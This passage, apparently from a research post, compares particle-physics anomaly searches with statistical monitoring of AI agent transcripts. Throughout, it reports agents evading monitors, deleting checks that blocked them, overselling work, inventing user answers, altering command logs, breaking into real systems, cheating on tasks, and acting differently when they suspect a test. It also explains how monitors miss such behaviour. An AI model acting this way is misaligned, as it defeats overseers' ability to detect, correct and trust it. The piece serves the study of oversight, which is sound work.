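AI auditors can add uncounted searches, because an auditor may try many conversations with a model and report only the most alarming. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the choice of information given to the auditor can matter too. Training can make the problem worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for findings that looked concerning, and it learned to manufacture them. They later had a judge compare pairs of investigations instead, and included models with nothing to find, which proved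 necessary to keep false positives low.

### A thousand transcripts may be only a few observations

The significance of a change in a rate also depends on the number of independent observations. Transcripts are often less independent than collisions because groups of them share a model, a task, a user or a faulty tool.

In the earlier example, an excess of 70 skipped tests was 5 sigma because chance moves the count by only about 14 if the 10,000 sessions are independent. Suppose instead that the sessions were 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and that an agent always skips the test on 2% of tasks and never on the rest. The count then depends only on how many of the tasks where the agent skips the test are in the set. Chance moves it by about 140, so an excess of 70 is only half a sigma.

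Real transcripts usually fall between these extremes. For groups of m sessions, the variance of the count grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same group. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9. Chance then moves the count by about 46, and the excess is 1.5 sigma. A correlation that seems small can therefore remove most of the evidence.

The margin of error on a published rate also depends on whether the sessions were independent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. If the sessions were independent, the 95% margin of error on each figure would be about 0.3 percentage points. They probably were not, because some came from the traffic of a single organization. If the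 variance were ten times larger, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

False alarms also come in groups. One unfamiliar tool might cause 20,000 of the 48,000 alarms in the earlier calculation, and a reviewer who understood this could probably dismiss most of them together.

### Incidents and rates

A significance test is useful when chance could explain the evidence, so an incident that investigators have verified doesn't need one. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that is true however many transcripts investigators read to establish it. Reading more transcripts gives investigators more false leads to check, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for a lead they confirm.

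Sound verification may need evidence from outside the transcript. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) notes that some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident developed ways to make a record of their commands show different actions from the ones they took. Logs from the affected company's servers would be harder for an agent to alter.

A claim about a rate needs more than verified incidents. Suppose an old and a new model each run the same number of sessions, and investigators verify one break-in by the old model and four by the new one. This is weak evidence that the new model is more dangerous, because if both models were equally likely to break in, the new one would still account for at least four of the five incidents about 19% of the time. If the four break-ins came from agents working together on one evaluation, they might count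 as a single observation.

Errors by the monitor can also distort a rate. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of failures and has a false positive rate of 5%. If it flags 5.9% of sessions, the estimated true rate is

(5.9% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) ≈ 1.0%

But if the false positive rate were really 5.5%, the estimate would be only 0.4%. A larger sample would not correct this error. Missing results cause a similar problem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, some runs had no verdict, so Gemini's true rate of reward hacking could be anywhere from 25.8% to 54.6%.

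### What a miss costs, and what an alarm costs

The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In particle physics, a false discovery can lead many researchers to waste work on a particle that doesn't exist. A later search can usually still find a missed particle, provided that the trigger keeps its events. Physicists therefore demand strong evidence before they announce a discovery.

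When the decision is only whether to read a transcript, the balance is usually the other way around. If reading lets a company prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

probability of failure > cost of reading / cost of a missed failure

If reading a transcript costs $10 and a missed failure costs $100,000, the company should read any transcript with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a failure. Checking 48,000 false alarms would cost $480,000, which is worth paying if the same threshold catches at least five failures. It would not be worth paying to catch minor faults that cost $100 each.

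Stronger responses to an anomaly need stronger evidence. If automatically stopping an agent wastes $1,000 of a customer's work but would prevent a $100,000 failure, the company should stop it only when the chance of that failure is above 1 in 100. A public claim that a new model misbehaves more often than its predecessor needs evidence closer to what physicists require for a new particle, because other people may act on the claim and it is hard to withdraw.

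These calculations assume that reviewers read every alarm with equal care. If reviewers start to skim after dismissing a thousand false alarms, lowering the threshold could make them recognize fewer failures, even though it sends them more.

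## How can a detector be tested, and its alarms followed up, when the target is unknown?

Nobody can test a detector directly on failures nobody has described, so physicists test two properties that, according to Amram and colleagues, every search needs. The method must not report excesses too often when the data contain only background, and it must find at least some known anomalies of a realistic size.

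Both tests are harder for weak supervision than for outlier detection, because a weakly supervised classifier changes with the data it searches. Physicists therefore have to test the whole procedure, including the training.

### Looking for false alarms in pure background

The simplest background test is to run the search on simulated collisions with no signal in them, where any excess must be false. The simulated events have to vary by chance as much as real ones. Simulators often produce too many events of one type, so physicists give each one a small weight to compensate. But 10,000 events with a weight of 0.01 vary less by chance than 100 ordinary events, so a classifier can learn from them more easily. Physicists avoid this by drawing each type of event in its natural proportion and counting every event once.

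The simulated background described in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* was smaller than the real dataset, equivalent to about 27 inverse femtobarns compared with 138. A bias grows in proportion to the number of events, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. A bias that produced a false excess of 0.5 sigma in the simulation would therefore produce one of about 1.1 sigma in the real data. Simulations also miss some features of real detectors.

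A second test uses real data from a control region, where physicists expect almost no signal. ATLAS and CMS used events in which the two jets were far apart in rapidity, a measure of direction relative to the beam. They assumed that the heavy particles they were looking for would usually produce jets closer together. But a particle that decays into three or more jets could appear in the control region, and physicists would then have to work out whether the excess came from a bias in the method or a new particle.

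ATLAS added a third test, described in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*:

1. Take a small random fraction of the events in the search region.
2. Train a generative network on them to learn how the properties of the jets vary with the mass of the pair.
3. Use the network to generate a full-sized artificial dataset, with masses drawn from the real data.
4. Run the complete search on it, and repeat with other artificial datasets.

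The small fraction makes any hidden signal too weak for the network to learn. Suppose the full data contain 300 signal events on top of 10,000 background events, an excess of 3 sigma. A random 5% would contain about 15 signal events and 500 background events, an excess of less than 0.7 sigma. ATLAS checked this by adding a signal to control-region data that was large enough to produce a 3 sigma excess in the search. The excess disappeared when the analysts put those data through the procedure.

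ATLAS required every mass window to pass all three tests, with a median significance below 1 sigma and a spread below 1. The lowest of the eight windows failed, and ATLAS dropped it. Amram and colleagues report that the artificial datasets revealed a significant bias at low masses that the other tests had not fully shown. ATLAS attributes the failure to a relation between the pair's mass and the individual jets' masses that differs between low and high masses.

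Passing the tests did not guarantee that the real data would behave like the artificial data. In the lowest remaining window, one version of the search found a deficit of 3.0 sigma that had not appeared in the tests. This may have been chance. A deficit does not look like a new particle, but a bias toward deficits could hide one. Artificial data can also make the test too easy, because a search that itself uses a generative network may reproduce another network's output more accurately than it reproduces real collisions.

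A company can run similar tests on agents by comparing a model with itself. Comparing transcripts from two different weeks is a harder test than comparing the random halves suggested earlier, because the users and their tasks will also have changed. But the company will have few weeks to compare, and if 20 independent comparisons produce no false alarm, it can rule out only a false positive rate above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

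### Adding signals of known size

Physicists test whether a search can find anything by adding different amounts of simulated signal and rerunning the whole search each time. CMS used this method, called signal injection, to measure its search's sensitivity. Amram and colleagues advise keeping the amounts realistic, since earlier searches would already have found a very large signal.

Testing a detector on only one kind of signal could lead a team to abandon a method that works on others. In a CMS test on simulated data, each method kept 1% of the background. When the signal had two prongs in each jet, CATHODE kept half of the signal events and the autoencoder kept 12%, while CWoLa Hunting was not sensitive to the signal. When the signal had three prongs in each jet, every method, including CWoLa Hunting, kept between 20% and 40% of the signal events.

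Researchers also need benchmarks for their results. A classifier trained on labeled examples of the signal shows roughly how well any method could do with the same measurements. The inclusive search is the minimum standard, and Amram and colleagues warn that even a classifier with an AUROC of about 0.7 may fail to improve on it.

A monitoring team could mix 10, 30, 100 and 300 transcripts of a known failure into 10,000 ordinary ones and see how many it takes before its method detects them. The added transcripts should differ from the ordinary ones only in the failure. If they came from another model or had a different date format, the detector could find them without learning anything about the failure. The safest source is the same agent doing the same kinds of tasks in the same week.

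### Rediscovering the top quark

Injected signals are simulated, so physicists also want to see a method find something real. CMS tested weak supervision on the top quark, a known particle that usually appears in pairs. A fast-moving top quark can produce a single wide jet, but ordinary jets vastly outnumber these. Among events with one jet near the top quark's mass, only about 1% contained top quark pairs. CMS looked for them without using labels:

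1. Randomly name the two jets in each event J1 and J2.
2. Choose a window of mass for J1. Events inside it form one sample, and events outside it form the other.
3. Using half of the data, train a classifier to tell the samples apart from the properties of J2 alone.
4. Apply the classifier to the other half, and keep the 0.1% of events with the most anomalous J2.
5. Look for a peak in the mass of J1.

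As in Tag N' Train, the two jets are nearly unrelated in ordinary events, so selecting on J2 should not create a false peak in J1. In a top quark pair, both jets can come from top quarks.

With a window of 145 to 250 GeV, clear peaks appeared near 175 GeV and 80 GeV. The first came from jets that contained a whole top quark decay, and the second from jets that contained only the W boson part. The significance was above 10 sigma by a rough calculation. The best classifier's improvement in significance was only about 15% smaller than that of a classifier trained with labels. But with a window of 65 to 150 GeV, which fits the top quark's mass poorly, the classifier did not learn to recognize top quarks.

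This is good evidence that weak supervision can work on real collisions, but weaker evidence about the CMS search for new particles, because the analysts already knew roughly which mass to look at and had to change both the training and the final fit for this test.

### Hidden signals and the LHC Olympics

In a blind analysis, physicists fix their choices before they see the result. They can fix the trained network itself if it is an outlier detector, but weak supervision trains the classifier on the real data, so they have to fix the training procedure and accept whatever classifier it produces.

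Blind analysis does not prevent developers from tuning a method to their test signals. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 20 planted failures, and each version has a true catch rate of 50%. By luck, the best version will typically catch about 14 of the 20. The team would report a catch rate of 70%, but the detector would catch only 50% of new failures of the same kind. The error would be larger if the new failures were of a different kind.

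*The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested anomaly detection methods on signals hidden from the entrants. More than a hundred researchers took part. The organizers gave them a labeled practice dataset, then three "black boxes" of simulated collisions with no labels. Entrants had to report a p-value for the hypothesis that there were no new particles, along with the properties of any they found.

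| Dataset | What it contained besides background |
|---|---|
| Practice | 100,000 signal events: a 3.5 TeV particle decaying into particles of 500 and 100 GeV |
| Box 1 | 834 signal events: a 3.823 TeV particle decaying into particles of 732 and 378 GeV |
| Box 2 | Nothing |
| Box 3 | 3,200 signal events: a 4.2 TeV particle decaying into two jets in 1,200 events and three jets in 2,000 |

Boxes 1 and 2 held a million events each. The organizers changed the simulation between datasets, so the background in the boxes differed slightly from the practice data. In Box 3, a search that detected only one of the two decays would not have shown a significant excess.

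One team trained its classifier on the labeled practice data and reached 95% accuracy there. For Box 1, the team reported a particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV that decayed into particles of 500 and 100 GeV. All three masses were wrong, and all three matched the practice signal. The team afterward described its method as specific to the kind of new physics it had trained on.

Entrants also reported particles at 4.2 and 4.8 TeV in Box 2, which contained no new particle. Another team's detector correctly flagged an unusual bump in Box 1, but a simulator setting had caused it rather than a new particle.

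Amram and colleagues recommend that future searches keep some test signals unused until the method is final, ideally with an outside party choosing them. They acknowledge that this may be difficult inside a large experiment.

### Planted failures in AI models

Researchers can plant a failure in an AI model by training it to misbehave in a particular way, so that they know the right answer when they test a detector on it. The tests of mechanistic anomaly detection described earlier used models with planted quirks, and the detectors' performance ranged from near-perfect to no better than guessing.

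A blind audit is closer to the LHC Olympics, because the investigators are not told what the flaw is. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated scorers used in AI training would rate highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams investigated the model without being told about this objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which could not inspect the model's internals or training data, did not. Four teams and one flaw are too few to estimate a success rate. The teams also knew it was an exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than someone checking an ordinary model.

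Companies can also replay recorded incidents, as OpenAI did when it tested its new safeguards on situations where a model had misbehaved. This resembles the top quark test because the failures are real, but it covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

It is unclear how closely planted failures resemble natural ones. Anthropic measured one part of the difference: whether staged sessions look real. In five scenarios designed to tempt a model into reward hacking, a language model compared transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, with real coding sessions. It picked the staged transcript as more realistic 4.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the figure to 32.8%. In very high-stakes or implausible scenarios, the task itself was the main sign that the session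 was staged.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, and a detector trained on staged failures may learn to recognize the staging. A failure staged in a realistic setting may still be unrealistic. In Dubey's tests, the outlier detector did well on some injected failures but ranked the 11 that arose on their own no higher than healthy runs.

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a public collection of 10,919 labeled agent transcripts that includes both natural misbehavior and misbehavior that researchers prompted. Researchers could study the difference by developing a detector on the prompted cases and testing it on the natural ones. The test would still cover only misbehavior that somebody had recognized.

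### From an alarm to a hypothesis

Analysts can tell from an excess that something differs from the background, but not what it is. CMS used two methods to identify the source of an excess, and tested both on the top quark.

The first is to compare flagged items with ordinary ones, one measurement at a time. The flagged jets were heavier than usual, contained signs of a bottom quark, and had three prongs. Vami gives the mass of the excess as about 173 GeV, the accepted mass of the top quark. In the detailed CMS paper, the flagged jets are nearer 190 GeV, on a mass scale that CMS had not specifically calibrated. Either way, a physicist who had never heard of the top quark would have learned that a heavy particle was decaying into three parts, one of them a bottom quark.

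The second method, permutation feature importance, measures how much each input affects the anomaly score. CMS took the 1% of events with the highest scores, replaced one measurement in each with the value from a random event, and recorded how much the score changed. Over 100 repetitions, the anomaly score changed most on average when CMS replaced the jet's mass, the score for bottom quarks, or a measure of three-pronged structure. Replacing the number of particles in the jet also had some effect, although flagged and ordinary jets had similar numbers of particles. The classifier may have used this number only in combination with other measurements, which would not show up when comparing flagged and ordinary jets one measurement at a time.

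The flagged items are a biased sample, because a classifier that favors three-pronged jets also selects ordinary jets that happen to have three prongs. In the software example, a detector that learned to flag skipped tests would flag all 270 sessions, though only 70 came from the new failure. If reviewers found that most of the flagged sessions involved slow projects, that pattern might hold only for the other 200.

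Reviewers also have to rule out faults in the records. For example, if a logging error deleted some test results, the agent would appear in the transcripts to have skipped those tests. The detector would have found a real pattern with a harmless cause, as with the simulator's bump in Box 1.

The next step is to turn the pattern into a specific claim, such as "since the update, the agent skips a test if its first attempt takes more than a minute". Anyone can check this by counting, without the original detector. A specific test is also usually more sensitive than the original detector.

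### Testing the hypothesis on unused data

The specific test needs data that wasn't used to form the hypothesis. If a team tracks 1,000 behaviors and none has really changed, the largest excess will typically be about 3.2 sigma. Retesting the behavior with that excess on the same sessions will give 3.2 sigma again, but on new sessions an excess that large would appear only about once in 1,500 tries.

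A look-elsewhere correction doesn't help once people have read the flagged sessions, because nobody knows how many hypotheses they might have formed. Amram and colleagues say that a targeted search of the same data can still be a useful check on the original excess, but that analysts should not report its p-value.

They suggest setting aside 20% to 50% of the data before the first search, and using it only to test a hypothesis that the search produces. The range follows from how significance depends on the amount of data. If the fraction held back is h, and the targeted test is k times as sensitive as the first search on the same amount of data, then

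expected significance in the held-back data / expected significance in the first search = k √(h / (1 − h))

If the targeted test is twice as sensitive as the original search on the same amount of data (k = 2), which Amram and colleagues consider reasonable given current methods, holding back 20% of the data makes the confirmation as powerful as the original search, because 2 × √(0.2/0.8) = 1. If the targeted test is no more sensitive, holding back 50% achieves the same result.

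Holding back data also weakens the first search. A signal that would give 5 sigma in all the data gives about 4.5 sigma in 80% of it and 3.5 sigma in half. The loss can be greater with weak supervision, because the classifier also has fewer signal events to learn from.

An experiment that is still running can use future data instead, and so can a company whose agents run every day. But the company may have replaced the model or fixed the fault by then, so holding back some sessions from the original period is still useful. The company can keep running its usual monitors on those sessions and respond to any harm they find, as long as it keeps the sessions out of the search for new hypotheses.

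### From reading transcripts to measuring a rate

Zhang's study of coding sessions, which the AI research nonprofit Transluce published on August 4, 2026, shows how to turn an observation about agents into a measurement. It began with people reading individual sessions and an earlier blog post about coding agents, and did not use an anomaly score. The researchers chose to study "overselling", which means giving the user a falsely favorable picture of the work, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a review or check without permission.

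In one case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 blank answers, and the agent made up the user's choices and recorded them as decisions. In a case of monitor evasion, an automatic check blocked an agent from making changes directly, and the agent deleted what triggered the check.

The researchers then wrote a rubric for each behavior, with a definition, a procedure and worked examples. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases marked as severe, and revised the rubrics. After several rounds, they had a second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the strongest case against each severe finding and decide whether to overturn it. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, about 8,600 in all.

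| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rates near 2% apply only to the public sessions. Across both sets combined, each rate is about 1.1%. The large difference between the sets shows how much a rate can depend on who uses the agents and for what.

Zhang reports that one user in the public set accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break. A rate of 1.9% is about 95 sessions, so all other users accounted for roughly 50. Many other sessions had no review process and so could not have contained evasion. The rate among sessions with a review process must therefore be higher than 1.9%, but Zhang does not give it.

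The rubric checks focused on false positives among severe cases, so the number of cases the judge missed is less clear. Zhang notes that lies of omission are harder to detect because the judge has to check the entire transcript for something that isn't there.

Zhang does not mention excluding the sessions used for discovery or revision from the final count. Including the 100 random sessions can't have changed the rates much, because they are only about 1% of the total and would contain about two severe cases of each behavior at a 2% rate. A more serious possibility is that the researchers fitted the rubrics to the kinds of cases that happened to occur in these data, which would make the judge less accurate elsewhere. People can still read the transcripts to confirm that the behaviors exist, but this possibility makes the rates less certain than their sample sizes suggest.

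A follow-up could freeze the rubrics and apply them to new sessions. *SWE-chat*, the source of the public sessions, automatically collects more sessions from open-source projects. The new sessions should come from different users, because one user accounted for almost half of the evasion cases, and more sessions from that user would partly repeat the first dataset.

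## Where does the comparison between particles and AI agents fail?

Collider searches assume that the background follows fixed laws, that the signal is rare, that particles behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, and that another team can check the result. These assumptions hold fairly well at the LHC, but each is doubtful for AI agents. Some of the resulting problems have better solutions than others.

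### Normal behavior has no fixed laws

The Standard Model was the same in 2018 as in 2016, so CMS could combine three years of collisions in one search. An agent's normal behavior changes with each new model, tool and group of users. In the earlier test of a trip planner, adding a harmless weather tool made most normal runs set off an alarm.

*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of respondents said their organizations were not at all effective at defining normal agent behavior and keeping that definition up to date. About two in five said they were very or extremely effective. The survey's sponsor, Abnormal AI, sells behavioral monitoring, so it benefits if companies think they need more of it. The respondents were also rating themselves, and their answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% said they were better prepared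 to detect unusual behavior from software accounts than from people, yet only about half kept baselines for agents, while 76% kept them for people's sign-ins. The survey is reasonable evidence that many teams find the problem hard, but it doesn't measure how many real failures they catch.

Agents that exist only for one short job are especially hard to judge. Pogorelec gives a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. Such a short-lived agent also has no history to compare its behavior with.

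Drift also limits how much data an analyst can combine, whereas physicists with a weak signal can usually wait for more collisions. Suppose a new failure raises the share of sessions with a skipped software test from 2% to 2.1%. At 10,000 sessions a week, the excess would take about 49 weeks to reach 5 sigma. If the company replaces the model every eight weeks, it will have only 80,000 sessions from each model, and the excess will be about 2 sigma.

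A team could keep updating its baseline, but then it might miss a failure that grows slowly. Suppose the share of skipped tests starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one would measure about 10 extra skipped tests, while chance alone moves the difference by about 20. It would probably never raise an alarm, even though the rate doubles to 4% in 20 weeks. The count in the last week would be 14 sigma above what the original 2% rate predicts.

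Many collider searches don't take their background from theory either. In a bump hunt, physicists estimate it from the sidebands, and a company can get a similar baseline by running the old and new models on a fixed set of tasks in the same week. The company can also run more sessions whenever it can afford them, without waiting a year, although repeated runs of one task give less information than runs of different tasks.

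However, a fixed set of tasks goes out of date. If users start giving agents a new kind of work, failures in that work won't appear in the old tasks. The company would still have to look at recent sessions, where changes in the model are hard to separate from changes in its users.

This objection holds against any permanent description of normal behavior, and against any monitoring method modeled on the older collider searches that compared all their data with a simulation. It is much weaker against comparisons between two samples collected under matched conditions.

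### Some failures are too common to stand out

Physicists can assume that an undiscovered particle is rare, because earlier experiments would have found a common one. But a common agent failure may go unnoticed for a long time if nobody has thought to check for it, and well-known failures can also be common.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

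OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Suppose an outlier detector records only whether an agent cheated, and scores each run by 1/p_b. If it trains on GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, a run with cheating scores 1/0.008 = 125 and an honest run scores about 1. If it trains on Grok 4.7's runs, a run with cheating scores 1/0.509 = 1.96 and an honest run scores 1/0.491 = 2.04, so the detector would rank honesty as slightly more unusual than cheating. A real detector would use many measurements, and some forms of cheating might still be rare enough to stand out, but it would learn the common forms as normal.

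Weak supervision fails too if both samples come from the same model and contain the same amount of cheating.

A team can avoid this problem by comparing the model with a reference from outside its own data, such as another model on the same tasks. The reference can include some cheating, but at a lower rate than the model being monitored. The table shows how Gray Swan's rates would affect a comparison with Grok 4.7.

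| Reference model | Cheating rate of the reference | Grok 4.7's rate divided by the reference's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.8 |

Cheating is less common in Grok 4.7's runs than in those of Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Gemini as the reference, a classifier would therefore treat cheating as a sign that a run came from Gemini, and would rank it below honest work when used to look for Grok's faults.

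A team looking for a failure that no one has described yet has no such table for picking a reference. Gray Swan could measure cheating because it had defined cheating first. Even with a definition, a measured rate may be low partly because the measurement missed some cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, presents its counts as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

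Comparing the agent with several reference models from different developers would reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. But if the agent and all the reference models share a fault, comparing them won't reveal it. To find it, the monitoring team would need a standard that doesn't come from a model's behavior, such as the user's instructions or a written rule about what the agent may do.

A reviewer can come across common failures by reading a few randomly chosen runs, without any statistical method. At a cheating rate of 50.9%, five such runs have a 97% chance of including at least one with cheating, though the reviewer still has to recognize it. The objection is therefore decisive against relying only on an outlier detector trained on a model's own runs, but fairly weak against a team that also reads random sessions and uses outside references.

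### Agents can react to being watched

A particle decays the same way whether or not a detector is running. Physicists rely on this when they add simulated signals to their data. If a search keeps 30% of the simulated events and the simulation is accurate, it should also keep about 30% of the real ones. A monitoring team can't make the same inference if an agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

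AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this and still behave normally, and the figure would mean less if the model considered it just as often in ordinary work. But AISI also found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes a similar concern at OpenAI, that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect.

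In an invented example, an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. It suspects a test in 96% of test sessions and 10% of ordinary ones. It would then misbehave in about 0.18% of test sessions and 1.8% of ordinary ones, a rate ten times higher. A larger test would measure the 0.18% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the 1.8%. Planted failures have the same problem if the agent recognizes them as staged.

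Improvements in behavior also become hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

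The same doubt affects Anthropic's attempt to recreate its own earlier break-ins in a simulation. In one recreated task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, where the models might behave better or worse.

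Training can change what a monitor can detect even if the model never suspects a test. Suppose a developer accidentally penalizes shortcuts that appear in a model's written reasoning. The model might then mention far fewer shortcuts, which could look like a great improvement. But if the share of shortcuts it leaves unmentioned rises from 10% to 35%, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect at most 65 of every 100 shortcuts, down from 90.

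Suppose a monitor catches 80 of every 100 failures, and a company uses its results to train the model. The training removes 90% of the failures that the monitor can detect and none of the others, so eight detectable failures and 20 undetectable ones remain. Alarms have fallen by 90%, but failures have fallen by only 72%, and the monitor now catches 29% of them. If the company still assumes that the monitor catches 80%, it will estimate that 10 failures remain when there are 28.

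One response is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, but a company that finds a fault will naturally want to train it away. It can train on one set of material and keep another only for measurement, much as physicists hold back data to confirm a result. Anthropic did this with biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way favors continuing the task. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that was kept out of training. This separation is hard to maintain for long, because developers who repeatedly use the same evaluation to choose between versions of a model are selecting for good results on it, even if they never train on it.

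Another reply is to use several kinds of evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The company based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, and later withdrew it after using other methods. In one of these, called resampling, researchers restart the model from partway through a transcript, change the evidence it sees, and check whether its actions change. Stronger evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, and clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

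Physicists can't replay a collision with one detail changed, so they have no equivalent of resampling. In this respect, agents are easier to study than particles.

The same investigation also showed why monitors need to use different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated as true. The company's live blocking monitors caught this kind of behavior reliably. Several monitors that all relied on the model's account would probably have failed together.

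This objection is the most serious, and collider statistics offer little help with it. A look-elsewhere correction or a larger sample deals with chance, but here the data depend on how people collect them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful. But a catch rate measured on one model in one set of tests is weak evidence about the next model in ordinary use.

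### The records are mostly private

When ATLAS and CMS reported a bump at 750 GeV, each had its own detector, staff and data, and each later checked the bump against new collisions. When an AI company finds something odd in its transcripts, usually no other company has a separate set to check it against. New data is easier to get, because agents run every day, but outsiders rarely see it.

Outside reviewers can fill part of this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the review.

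The investigators planned to stay for only two days. OpenAI invited them back to answer their questions about how it had put the datasets together, and again to provide a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Anthropic similarly found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. In both cases, the outside review improved the data as well as providing a second opinion.

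Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four break-ins. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents.

The terms of such reviews vary widely. METR (2026) based its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block that review, though it removed nothing.

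Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms in October, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

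Readers may still see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't examine.

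SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. The essay was written a month before Anthropic announced the October terms, which rule out a veto and so address one possible worry. Six researchers is still a small team for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts, and an arrangement that depends on the company's consent is weaker than one required by law.

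METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independent judgment, although it doesn't answer the complaint about authority.

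A fully independent review of the same transcripts is like a second team reanalyzing CMS data. It can expose a mistake in the analysis but may repeat any error in the recording, so it isn't replication. Outside tests that produce their own transcripts, such as those by Gray Swan and AISI, are closer to a separate experiment. Other researchers can also test a released model themselves, but they don't have access to unreleased models or private customer sessions, so the company still controls the only data on those.

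Companies could reduce this difficulty because, unlike a model's reaction to being watched, it comes mostly from how they arrange access. For example, a company could give two outside teams separate random samples of its transcripts and let each publish without seeing the other's results. Any faults in the company's records would still affect both teams, but each team would decide for itself which transcripts looked suspicious.
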